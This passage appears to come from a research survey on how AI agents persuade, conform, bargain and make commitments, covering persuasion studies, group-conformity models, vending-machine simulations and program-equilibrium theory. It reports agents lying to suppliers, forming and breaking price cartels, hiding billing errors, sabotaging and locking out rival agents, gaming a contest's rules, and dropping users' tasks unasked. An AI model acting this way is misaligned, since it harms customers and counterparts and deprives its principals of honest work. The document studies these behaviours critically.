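| Repetition | 26.0 | 55.3 | 73.1 |
| Conformity (others already agree) | 20.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |
| Flattery | 20.8 | 34.1 | 65.5 |

Fluency made persuasion more successful with all four models, and flattery made it less successful. When the false claim was about a person, flattery cut GPT-4o's success rate from 23.5% to 8.0%. The effects of the other strategies depended on the model. Scarcity worked well on LLaMA but hardly at all on Qwen, while repetition showed the opposite pattern. Because each model faced itself, Falcon's high success rates could mean that it argues well or that it gives in easily.

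Ju and colleagues also trained the three open models on examples of strategies that had succeeded and failed, and conclude that models can learn to choose the right strategy. The most direct test of this is how well the trained models did when they weren't told which strategy to use. LLaMA's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, but Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%. These figures suggest that the models learned very little about choosing a strategy.

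Persuasion was also fairly shallow. Listeners that had read the argument gave the false answer less often when the researchers then reworded the question. The messages had changed the models' answers to the original question more than their answers about the subject in general.

### Model judges who hear both sides

In all these experiments, the listener heard only one side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied a listener that hears both sides. They had models decide 15 real court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The original judges had disagreed on every case, so there was no agreed right answer.

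Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. Twenty model versions, some the same as the advocates and some different, then acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, and the two arguments always came from different advocates. The main experiment had about 24,000 trials.

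The software assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would win half of its cases if arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure how persuadable a judge is by how far the results depart from 50%. If one advocate wins 75% of its cases against another, the judge's score for that pair is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most one-sided pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90%. GPT-5.1 was generally the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest.

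A low score can mean that a judge has formed its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and picks almost at random. To separate the two, the researchers swapped the order of the arguments in some trials. In others, they asked for a verdict without any arguments and then gave the judge a single argument for the opposite side. Results for five of the judges, in percent, were:

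| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Verdict changed when order swapped | Verdict changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 60.3 | 18 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 62.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.5 | 16 | 76 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9 | 58 | 82 |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 have similar scores in the first column, where GPT-5-nano looks like the most independent judge, but they differ in the other two tests. Swapping the arguments changed GPT-5-nano's verdict more than half the time, and most one-sided arguments swayed it. GPT-5.1 mostly kept to its verdict in both tests. Anyone choosing a model to weigh competing claims, including one that supervises other AI systems, would need all three columns to tell these two apart.

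In one variant of the one-sided test, the judge also saw its own earlier verdict, followed by a message from the user arguing against it. The GPT models defended their earlier verdicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of these trials, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the figure rose from 29% to 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, in which models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. An agent might have the same weakness if its software presents a counterpart's messages as if they came from its own user.

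The legal experiment also gives some reason to doubt that length bias is universal. The advocate that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro. All the arguments had the same word limit, so this does not test length directly, but it suggests that a larger, newer model does not necessarily favor the advocate that makes more points.

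The content of the arguments also played some part. In a separate test, an advocate that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments faced a copy of itself that had not. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32. Most of the individual differences were small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the better-informed copy came out ahead all eight times.

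### Persuading people is a different skill

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the model judges consistently did. The model judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates did not consider important. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance, so these two people are a poor guide to what lawyers in general find convincing.

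Persuading an AI agent differs from persuading a person in other, more obvious ways. Random tokens raised Hunyuan's success against Qwen by 15 points, but a human reader would probably take them for a fault and trust the message less. Prompt injection works only on machines. A persuader can build trust with a person over months, but not with an agent that remembers nothing of earlier conversations.

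Persuasion may also occur at different points in human conversations and model-written ones. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained simple classifiers to detect signs of persuasion in a model's internal activity as it read a conversation. In conversations between people about giving to charity, these signs were clearest around the middle. In dialogues written by a model, they were clearest in the last one or two turns. The difference is partly due to format, since the human conversations were about twice as long and ended with goodbyes.

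A model's record with people is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against other agents. A company has to test its purchasing agent against a supplier's agent to find out whether it can resist one.

### Influence along a chain of agents

An agent's claim may reach its final listener through other agents. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having one model try to persuade an intermediary, which then argued to a final listener for whatever answer it had settled on. On factual questions, the first model's influence was often weaker through an intermediary. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan in 54.2% of cases directly, but in only 19.6% when going through Llama-3-8B.

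Persuasion should succeed less often through an intermediary, because both the intermediary and the final listener must be convinced. If a persuader convinces the intermediary 60% of the time, and the intermediary then convinces the final listener 50% of the time, the false answer gets through in 30% of cases. The intermediary may also pass on the conclusion without the details that made the argument convincing.

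On matters of opinion, however, a chain sometimes did better than direct contact. The researchers had Llama-3-8B try to influence DeepSeek-R1 through up to three intermediaries, with these success rates in percent:

| Intermediaries | Opinions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| One | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| Two | 31.7 | 8.2 |
| Two, in the opposite order | 22.2 | 10.0 |
| Three | 21.2 | 5.7 |

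Zhao and colleagues suggest that an intermediary can restate an argument in a style that suits the final listener better. But in each of the longer chains, DeepSeek-R1 heard from a model other than Llama, and that model may have been more persuasive. To test whether the chain itself adds anything, the researchers would have to compare it with the last intermediary arguing alone. Another of their examples of amplification, a rise from 63.9% to 65.5%, is small enough to be due to chance.

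An agent that resists a claim made to it directly may accept the same claim when another agent repeats it. Testing each pair of agents in isolation could miss this.

### Agreement without argument

Agents can also come to agree without anyone making an argument. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two options, with no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random one. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' current choices, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. ScienceAlert, reporting on the version published in Science Advances in 2026, adds that the agents were not rewarded for agreeing or told to follow the majority.

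Nearly all of the ten models the researchers tested followed the same formula:

P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent picks the first option. The group's current balance, m, is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

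Suppose that 60 of 100 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, each agent that chooses again has a 77% chance of picking the first option. Once all have chosen again, about 77 agents will favour it. This raises m to 0.54 and the probability to 96%, and after another round the group is close to unanimous. If β is only 0.5, the probability at the start is 55%, and the majority shrinks. A small majority grows if β is above 1 and disappears if β is below 1.

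Complete agreement requires a stronger pull (β), because a single dissenter breaks it. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is below one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so above a certain group size the agents were unlikely to reach full agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tested. In groups of 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached full agreement. All of these models are obsolete, but the more capable ones could generally reach full agreement in larger groups.

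The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people that humans are thought to manage in an informal group. The comparison is strained, because people did not perform this task, and human groups rely on relationships and shared goals that the experiment left out. In practice, agreement among agents may be weaker evidence than it seems. If 45 of 50 agents favour the same supplier, most may have copied the others, in which case their agreement adds little to the judgement of the first few.

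AI agents follow a majority more readily when a question has no right answer. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, telling a model that others already believed a false claim made persuasion less successful with LLaMA and GPT-4o and slightly more successful with Falcon. Those models had some knowledge of the facts, and their only evidence that others agreed was the persuader's claim.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the group experiment with 100 pairs of political and social positions, on which models do have preferences. They added a term h to the formula to represent the strength of that preference, so that P depends on β(m + h). A model's preference can then conflict with the majority's position.

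In one test, groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups moved towards it and others away from it, and when 90% did, almost all groups stayed with it. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups returned to renewable energy whatever the starting split, because the model's preference was strong enough to overcome an opposing majority.

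The researchers then added agents that never changed their position, and later removed them. When 35 of these agents pushed a group of 50 towards biological sex classification, the group stayed there after they were removed. No agent remembered the pressure, but each still saw the majority it had created. On the topic of energy, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

The outsiders in this example amounted to 70% of the original group, so it does not show that small numbers of hostile agents can permanently shift a group, as De Marzo and colleagues warn. They call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the position its models would not otherwise favour, but on a disputed political question that does not mean the result is contrary to human values. The finding that carries over to other settings is that a test of one agent can't predict what a group of its copies will choose.

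Testing a small group of agents may not show how a larger group will behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes populations of agents that had to agree on one of two words. As the population grew, one word won more often, and beyond a certain size it won every time the agents reached agreement. With Llama and the words "short" and "tall", this happened with only two agents. With Qwen and the words "Black" and "White", the outcome still varied in populations of up to about 10,000.

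## Do agents keep their word, and whose side do they take?

In simulated markets, AI agents from several companies have lied to suppliers, fixed prices with competitors and then broken those agreements. Their behaviour varies a lot between models, and the more capable models are not consistently more honest. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, and several of these scored the agents only on the money they made.

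An agent can deceive its counterpart, for example by inventing a rival offer. It can also collude with its counterpart against somebody else, as when two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high for customers. Or it can favour the counterpart over its own principal, for example by paying more than it had to in order to benefit the other side.

Deception and collusion usually make money for the principal, at least until somebody finds out, so a firm that looks only at profits would think its agent was doing a good job. An agent that favours the counterpart costs the principal money, but the firm can easily mistake this for poor bargaining.

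### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its main simulation, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and answer customer complaints. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

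In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. In July 2026 Andon Labs ran six Arena games with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could complain to a simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

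GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price floor, $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be punished or disqualified.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also tried to divide the market by product type so that each machine would face no competition for what it sold. It became a wholesaler to its competitors, offered them discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model at one point recognised that price-fixing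 could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made, because a model that breaks 11 out of 40 is more reliable than one that breaks two out of two. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 was planning to undercut its competitors on the most profitable products while it was agreeing on minimum prices with them, so changed circumstances don't fully explain its broken agreements.

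The count also includes every broken agreement as a failure, although customers are better off when a cartel falls apart. An agent that kept to every agreed price floor would get a perfect score but harm customers more than one that broke them.

### Why undercutting by a cent pays

Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle and earns $6.50. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20 that day, which is $12.70 more.

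How quickly the agent that broke the agreement loses its gain depends on how the others respond. If they only match the new price, each agent earns $6.40 a day after that. This is 10 cents less than if the agreement had held, so the agent would take 127 days to lose what it gained on the first day. If the others instead drop to the wholesale price of $1.50, it loses the full $6.50 a day and its first-day gain within two days.

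Economists use this reasoning to explain how a cartel can hold together without a contract. The threat of a permanent price war deters each of the three sellers from cheating if δ, the measure of patience in Rubinstein's model, is above about 0.66. Software that acts every day and isn't in a hurry should easily meet that condition. In the reported exchange, however, Opus 5 matched the cheater's price the next day, which barely punishes the cheater in this example.

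It also saved customers only one cent compared with the agreed price. At $2.14, they were still paying 64 cents more than the wholesale price. So even many broken agreements don't mean that the agents were competing properly.

Breaking more promises didn't win the July games either. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

### Inventing a cheaper supplier

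In September 2026 Andon Labs repeated the exercise with three newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. They played four Arena games against one another, and each also ran a machine alone six times. None of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

All three lied to their suppliers, though. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the fake price, so the lie saved 35 cents a can, or about a quarter of the cost. In another run, the model lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as the prices of a distributor that had just closed. It also said it had bought from this distributor for months, when it had done so for only about three weeks.

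A supplier's agent could protect itself against such lies by asking for an invoice or ignoring quotes it can't check. If it ignores all of them, an honest buyer who really has a cheaper offer also loses some bargaining power.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule could miss an invented offer when there is no true figure to compare it with and the model doesn't write down what it is doing. A model that reveals less of its reasoning might therefore look more honest.

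GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge it for, and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to competitors as well as suppliers. When it received a shipment twice by mistake, it said nothing and recorded this in its notes as a policy.

### Fixing prices without talking

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studied collusion in a simpler setting. Three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost, sold the same product. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own profit. This is a Bertrand game. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, sellers who compete for a single round should undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

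When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that they all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and that a price war would only destroy their margins, and it offered to coordinate which products each would sell. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed as hard as they could. That price would be close to 10, so the evidence for collusion would be how far above 10 the agents priced, which Anthropic doesn't report.

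Agents can also arrive at the same price without any signal, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. If several shops use the same model to set prices, each agent may work out separately that a high price is best as long as everyone charges it.

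That would be a problem for competition law, which mostly punishes agreements. An investigator can read messages left in a private channel, but agents that only watch a public price board leave no record except their prices, and it is ordinary for businesses to look at competitors' prices before setting their own.

Similar behaviour doesn't always help the agents. Anthropic also had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their results.

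### Who believes the liar?

A lie about a rival offer works only if the other side believes it. To measure whether an agent believes lies, Anthropic had one make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripts, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others.

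Newer models generally coped better with a dishonest scout. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models on the route task fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic also compared the models with two simple rules. One gave every scout's reports equal weight, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it.

An agent could also do well on this test by distrusting everyone who disagrees with the majority, so Anthropic ran a second experiment in which that would be a mistake. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something that the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right option. To succeed, the agents had to share their private facts and believe one another.

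Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could understand the evidence but failed to combine it when working in groups.

Anthropic warns that making agents more suspicious would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. A general instruction to be sceptical would do that, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests, more like the good listener in the earlier example, who accepted most corrections and few false claims. All the agents were Claude models, and the liar followed a script, so it couldn't choose when to mix truths with its lies as a skilled negotiator might.

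### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In another experiment, each agent was trying to do exactly what its user had asked, but only one could succeed. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to convert one piece of software to another programming language, and gave each copy a different target language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use, and ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

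Every model soon assumed that the others were getting in its way on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage one another. They undid one another's work, locked one another out of the system and disguised their own software as something harmless. Some runs ended when one agent shut out the rest by force, and some when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted and agreed on a truce.

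With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, so fewer than half ended in a truce. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which are between these in age, most conflicts ended within two hours, either by truce or by force.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of its runs one agent first won by force and then gave the others their access back. In a real company, an agent that did this could cause damage before it restored access. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve a conflict doesn't simply improve with other abilities, and that a more capable model can also take forceful action faster.

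The truces also differed in how well they served the people who had given the instructions. In many of them, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which is probably what all three users would have wanted. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language the software ran best in. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping".

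The losing agents kept their word and abandoned their tasks. As a result, two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them. A contest like this is a reasonable way to settle a dispute between colleagues, but it is less reasonable when the agents work for competing firms and one gives up its firm's contract because it lost a game whose rules the other side had picked.

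### Caring about the other side

The agents that lost the contest may have thought it was fair. An agent could also concede because it puts some weight on its counterpart's welfare, and even a small weight can leave its principal much worse off.

Take the seller with a limit of 60 and the buyer with a limit of 100 again. Suppose the buyer's agent counts each unit that the seller gains as worth a quarter of a unit to itself. At a price p, it values the deal at:

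(100 − p) + 0.25 × (p − 60) = 85 − 0.75p

This is above zero for any price below about 113, so the agent would be willing to pay more than its principal's limit of 100 unless something stops it. If the seller's agent cares only about its own side, Nash's rule now gives a price of about 87 instead of 80, and the buyer's gain drops from 20 to about 13.

If both agents care about each other equally, the price goes back to 80 and neither principal loses on price. The principals may even gain. In the slow-delivery example, a buyer's agent that cares about the seller has less reason to exaggerate the cost of a delay, so the agents are more likely to discover that slow delivery is better for both sides. They are also less likely to lose a worthwhile deal by each holding out for a little more.

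An agent's regard for the other side therefore helps when it is mutual and hurts the principal whose agent has more of it. This would matter most if a model cared more about agents from its own family. Two firms using such a model might find it easy to cooperate. But if only one AI company's models behaved this way, a buyer might get a worse price from a supplier whose agent used the same model as its own, and have no way of telling why.

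The July vending games can't show whether models favour their own family, because each agent came from a different company and none knew which models it was dealing with. In the software conflict, copies of the same model attacked one another, so being copies doesn't guarantee that agents will take each other's side, though these agents may not have known they were copies.

Ordinary bargaining results aren't enough to identify this kind of regard. Qwen's sellers gave away a lot of surplus in Liang and Xu's experiment, and buyers' agents in other studies revealed their budgets. Concern for the other side could explain both, but so could weak bargaining skills or a general eagerness to agree. A better test would remove the bargaining and let a buyer's agent choose between two contracts, one that gives its principal 20 and the seller 20, and one that gives its principal 18 and the seller 40.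 An agent that regularly picks the second is giving up its principal's money for the seller's benefit. Repeating the choice with different names for the seller's model would show whether the agent favours particular models.

### Are more capable models more honest?

Andon Labs has run enough models through its simulation for a rough comparison. These are the average final balances when each model ran a vending machine alone, together with whether Andon Labs found it lying to suppliers:

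| Model | Final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

GPT-6 Astra made the most money and was honest, so lying isn't necessary to make money in this simulation. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, came second and did lie. Sol earned 93% as much as Astra and cost an eighth as much to run, so a firm that compared only profit and price would probably choose Sol.

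An agent's honesty towards suppliers is also a poor guide to whether it will collude with competitors. Andon Labs cites OpenAI's earlier models as its example of performing well without misconduct, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor to its competitors in July and then broke it. Opus 5.5 refused every cartel but lied to suppliers.

Anthropic's models have not become steadily more or less prone to collusion and deception. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels, no deception and lower earnings. Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, formed cartels in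 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 colluded in every game in July, while Opus 5.5 colluded in none in September.

With so few runs, some of these differences could be luck. Even if the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap as large as 9 out of 12 against 4 out of 12 would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it dealt with the other agents far more than Opus 4.8 did. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to luck or a lack of opportunity, because Opus 5.5 had plenty of opportunities and wrote that it was rejecting them.

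The balances in the table can't show that refusing to collude lowered the profits of Anthropic's models, although Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both earned less than the models before them. Opus 5.5 ran its machine alone and had no competitors to collude with, so refusing to join cartels can't have lowered its balance. The difference between its balance and Opus 5's is also within the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

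A model's record in one setting doesn't carry over to another either. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 in the vending simulation. In Anthropic's software conflict, the same model disguised a program that shut down its rivals' work with an innocent-looking name, and in one run it later admitted that it had behaved badly. TechFeed reports that, just before the vending results became public, Anthropic presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be correct, because a model that rarely deceives its user may still deceive a supplier on the user's behalf.

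Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence for the view that capability helps. It was the best at spotting a liar, listening to colleagues with new information and ending a conflict in a truce. But the first two involve judging other agents' honesty, and a model that is good at this could also be good at working out which lies others will believe.

### Would they do it outside a simulation?

Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged the models in the vending games knew they were in a simulation. In that case, lying about a competitor's price may be no worse than bluffing at poker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know whether they are playing a game, but nobody has shown that current models can reliably tell.

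Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Andon Labs' short X post *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) described that model as more aligned than earlier ones but "scared of getting caught". If that is why it stopped lying, it might lie again in a job where it thinks nobody is checking. We therefore can't tell from the simulation whether real agents would be more or less honest.

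The scoring may also explain this behaviour. A model whose only measure of success is its bank balance has little reason to pay refunds, and Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 across six games, according to TechRepublic. Management never responded to complaints, which may have taught the agents that breaking rules had no consequences. Anthropic's pricing game had a similar bias, because each agent had instructions to maximise its profit.

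A company could tell its agent to obey competition law and make no false statements to suppliers. Running the same games with that instruction added would test whether it works. If the cartels and fake quotes disappeared, the problem would mostly be careless instructions. Opus 5 gives some reason to doubt that they would, since it brought up the law against price-fixing without being prompted and this didn't stop it for long.

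In the software conflict, the agents sabotaged one another because each had an instruction to finish and something kept undoing its work. They had an ordinary programming task and no money to earn, so profit can't explain the sabotage. The same thing could easily happen to two agents in the same company whose managers haven't spoken to each other.

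## Can software agents make promises that people cannot?

The agents in the vending-machine games broke their price agreements because nothing enforced them. In theory, software can solve this problem in a way people can't, because one program can read the code that decides what the other will do. Game theorists have worked out in some detail what such programs could promise each other. The theory fits language models badly, since nobody can determine a model's strategy by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

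### A promise that neither side can believe

Suppose two firms agree to swap research data. Their agents send the files at the same moment, and each can send either the real data or junk. The table shows what each firm gains, with firm A's gain first:

| | B sends real data | B sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| A sends real data | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A sends junk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. If firm B is honest, firm A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by being honest. A does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 2 each when they could have had 3. The firms will never deal with each other again, so neither can threaten to retaliate later.

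Promising to be honest doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that a binding commitment by only one firm doesn't lead to cooperation in this game either. If A proves that it will send the real data, B sends junk and gets 4. Each firm needs to make a binding promise to be honest if the other is.

People make conditional promises through contracts, which bind each party only if the other signs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an economics paper on such promises, also mentions shops that promise to match a competitor's price. But a contract needs a court that can find out who cheated, and a lawsuit would cost more than many of the small deals agents might make are worth. Programs that can read each other's code could make conditional promises without a court.

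### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action. He starts from an observation by the mathematician John von Neumann that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, which other programs can read. Both firms could therefore submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

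Here, cooperating means sending the real data and defecting means sending junk. If both firms submit the program, the texts match and each firm gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's program defects, and B gets at most 2. Either firm therefore loses by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only its own. The program only compares the two texts, so it avoids an endless loop in which each program tries to predict the other.

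The same method can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents, which is 2 in this example. A could submit a program under which B always sends real data but A does so only 60% of the time. If B submits the same text, A gets 3.4 on average and B gets 2.2, which is a bad deal for B but still better than 2. Agents can believe each other's promises by reading the code, but they still have to bargain over what to promise.

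### Why exact matching is fragile

If A submits the 60% program and B submits the equal one, the texts don't match and both firms get 2. They also get 2 if the programs are identical except for a comment or an extra space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the matching program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A firm could give its program a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to vet each one in advance.

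A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, this rule looks circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems just as plausible that both fail to find a proof and defect as that both find one and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. It applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

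Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and P would be true. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. Real programs can't search forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on the length of proofs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

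The same logic can make more trusting programs do worse. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When two of these meet, a proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If they search long enough, they find it and defect, getting 2 each, while two of the more suspicious FairBots get 3 each.

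The trusting program's choice also depends on how long a proof it can write. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters.

Critch and colleagues left several such match-ups as open problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when the trusting program meets the suspicious one, and proof-checking software verified the answer. This was an open problem even though each program is only about five lines long, so a firm that relied on much longer ones could easily misjudge what it had promised.

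FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBots and other PrudentBots, but defects against programs that always cooperate. A principal interested only in money would prefer PrudentBot, which puts agents that always cooperate at a disadvantage.

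### Running the other program instead

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. But if each program runs the other, they keep starting new simulations and never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program does when playing against it.

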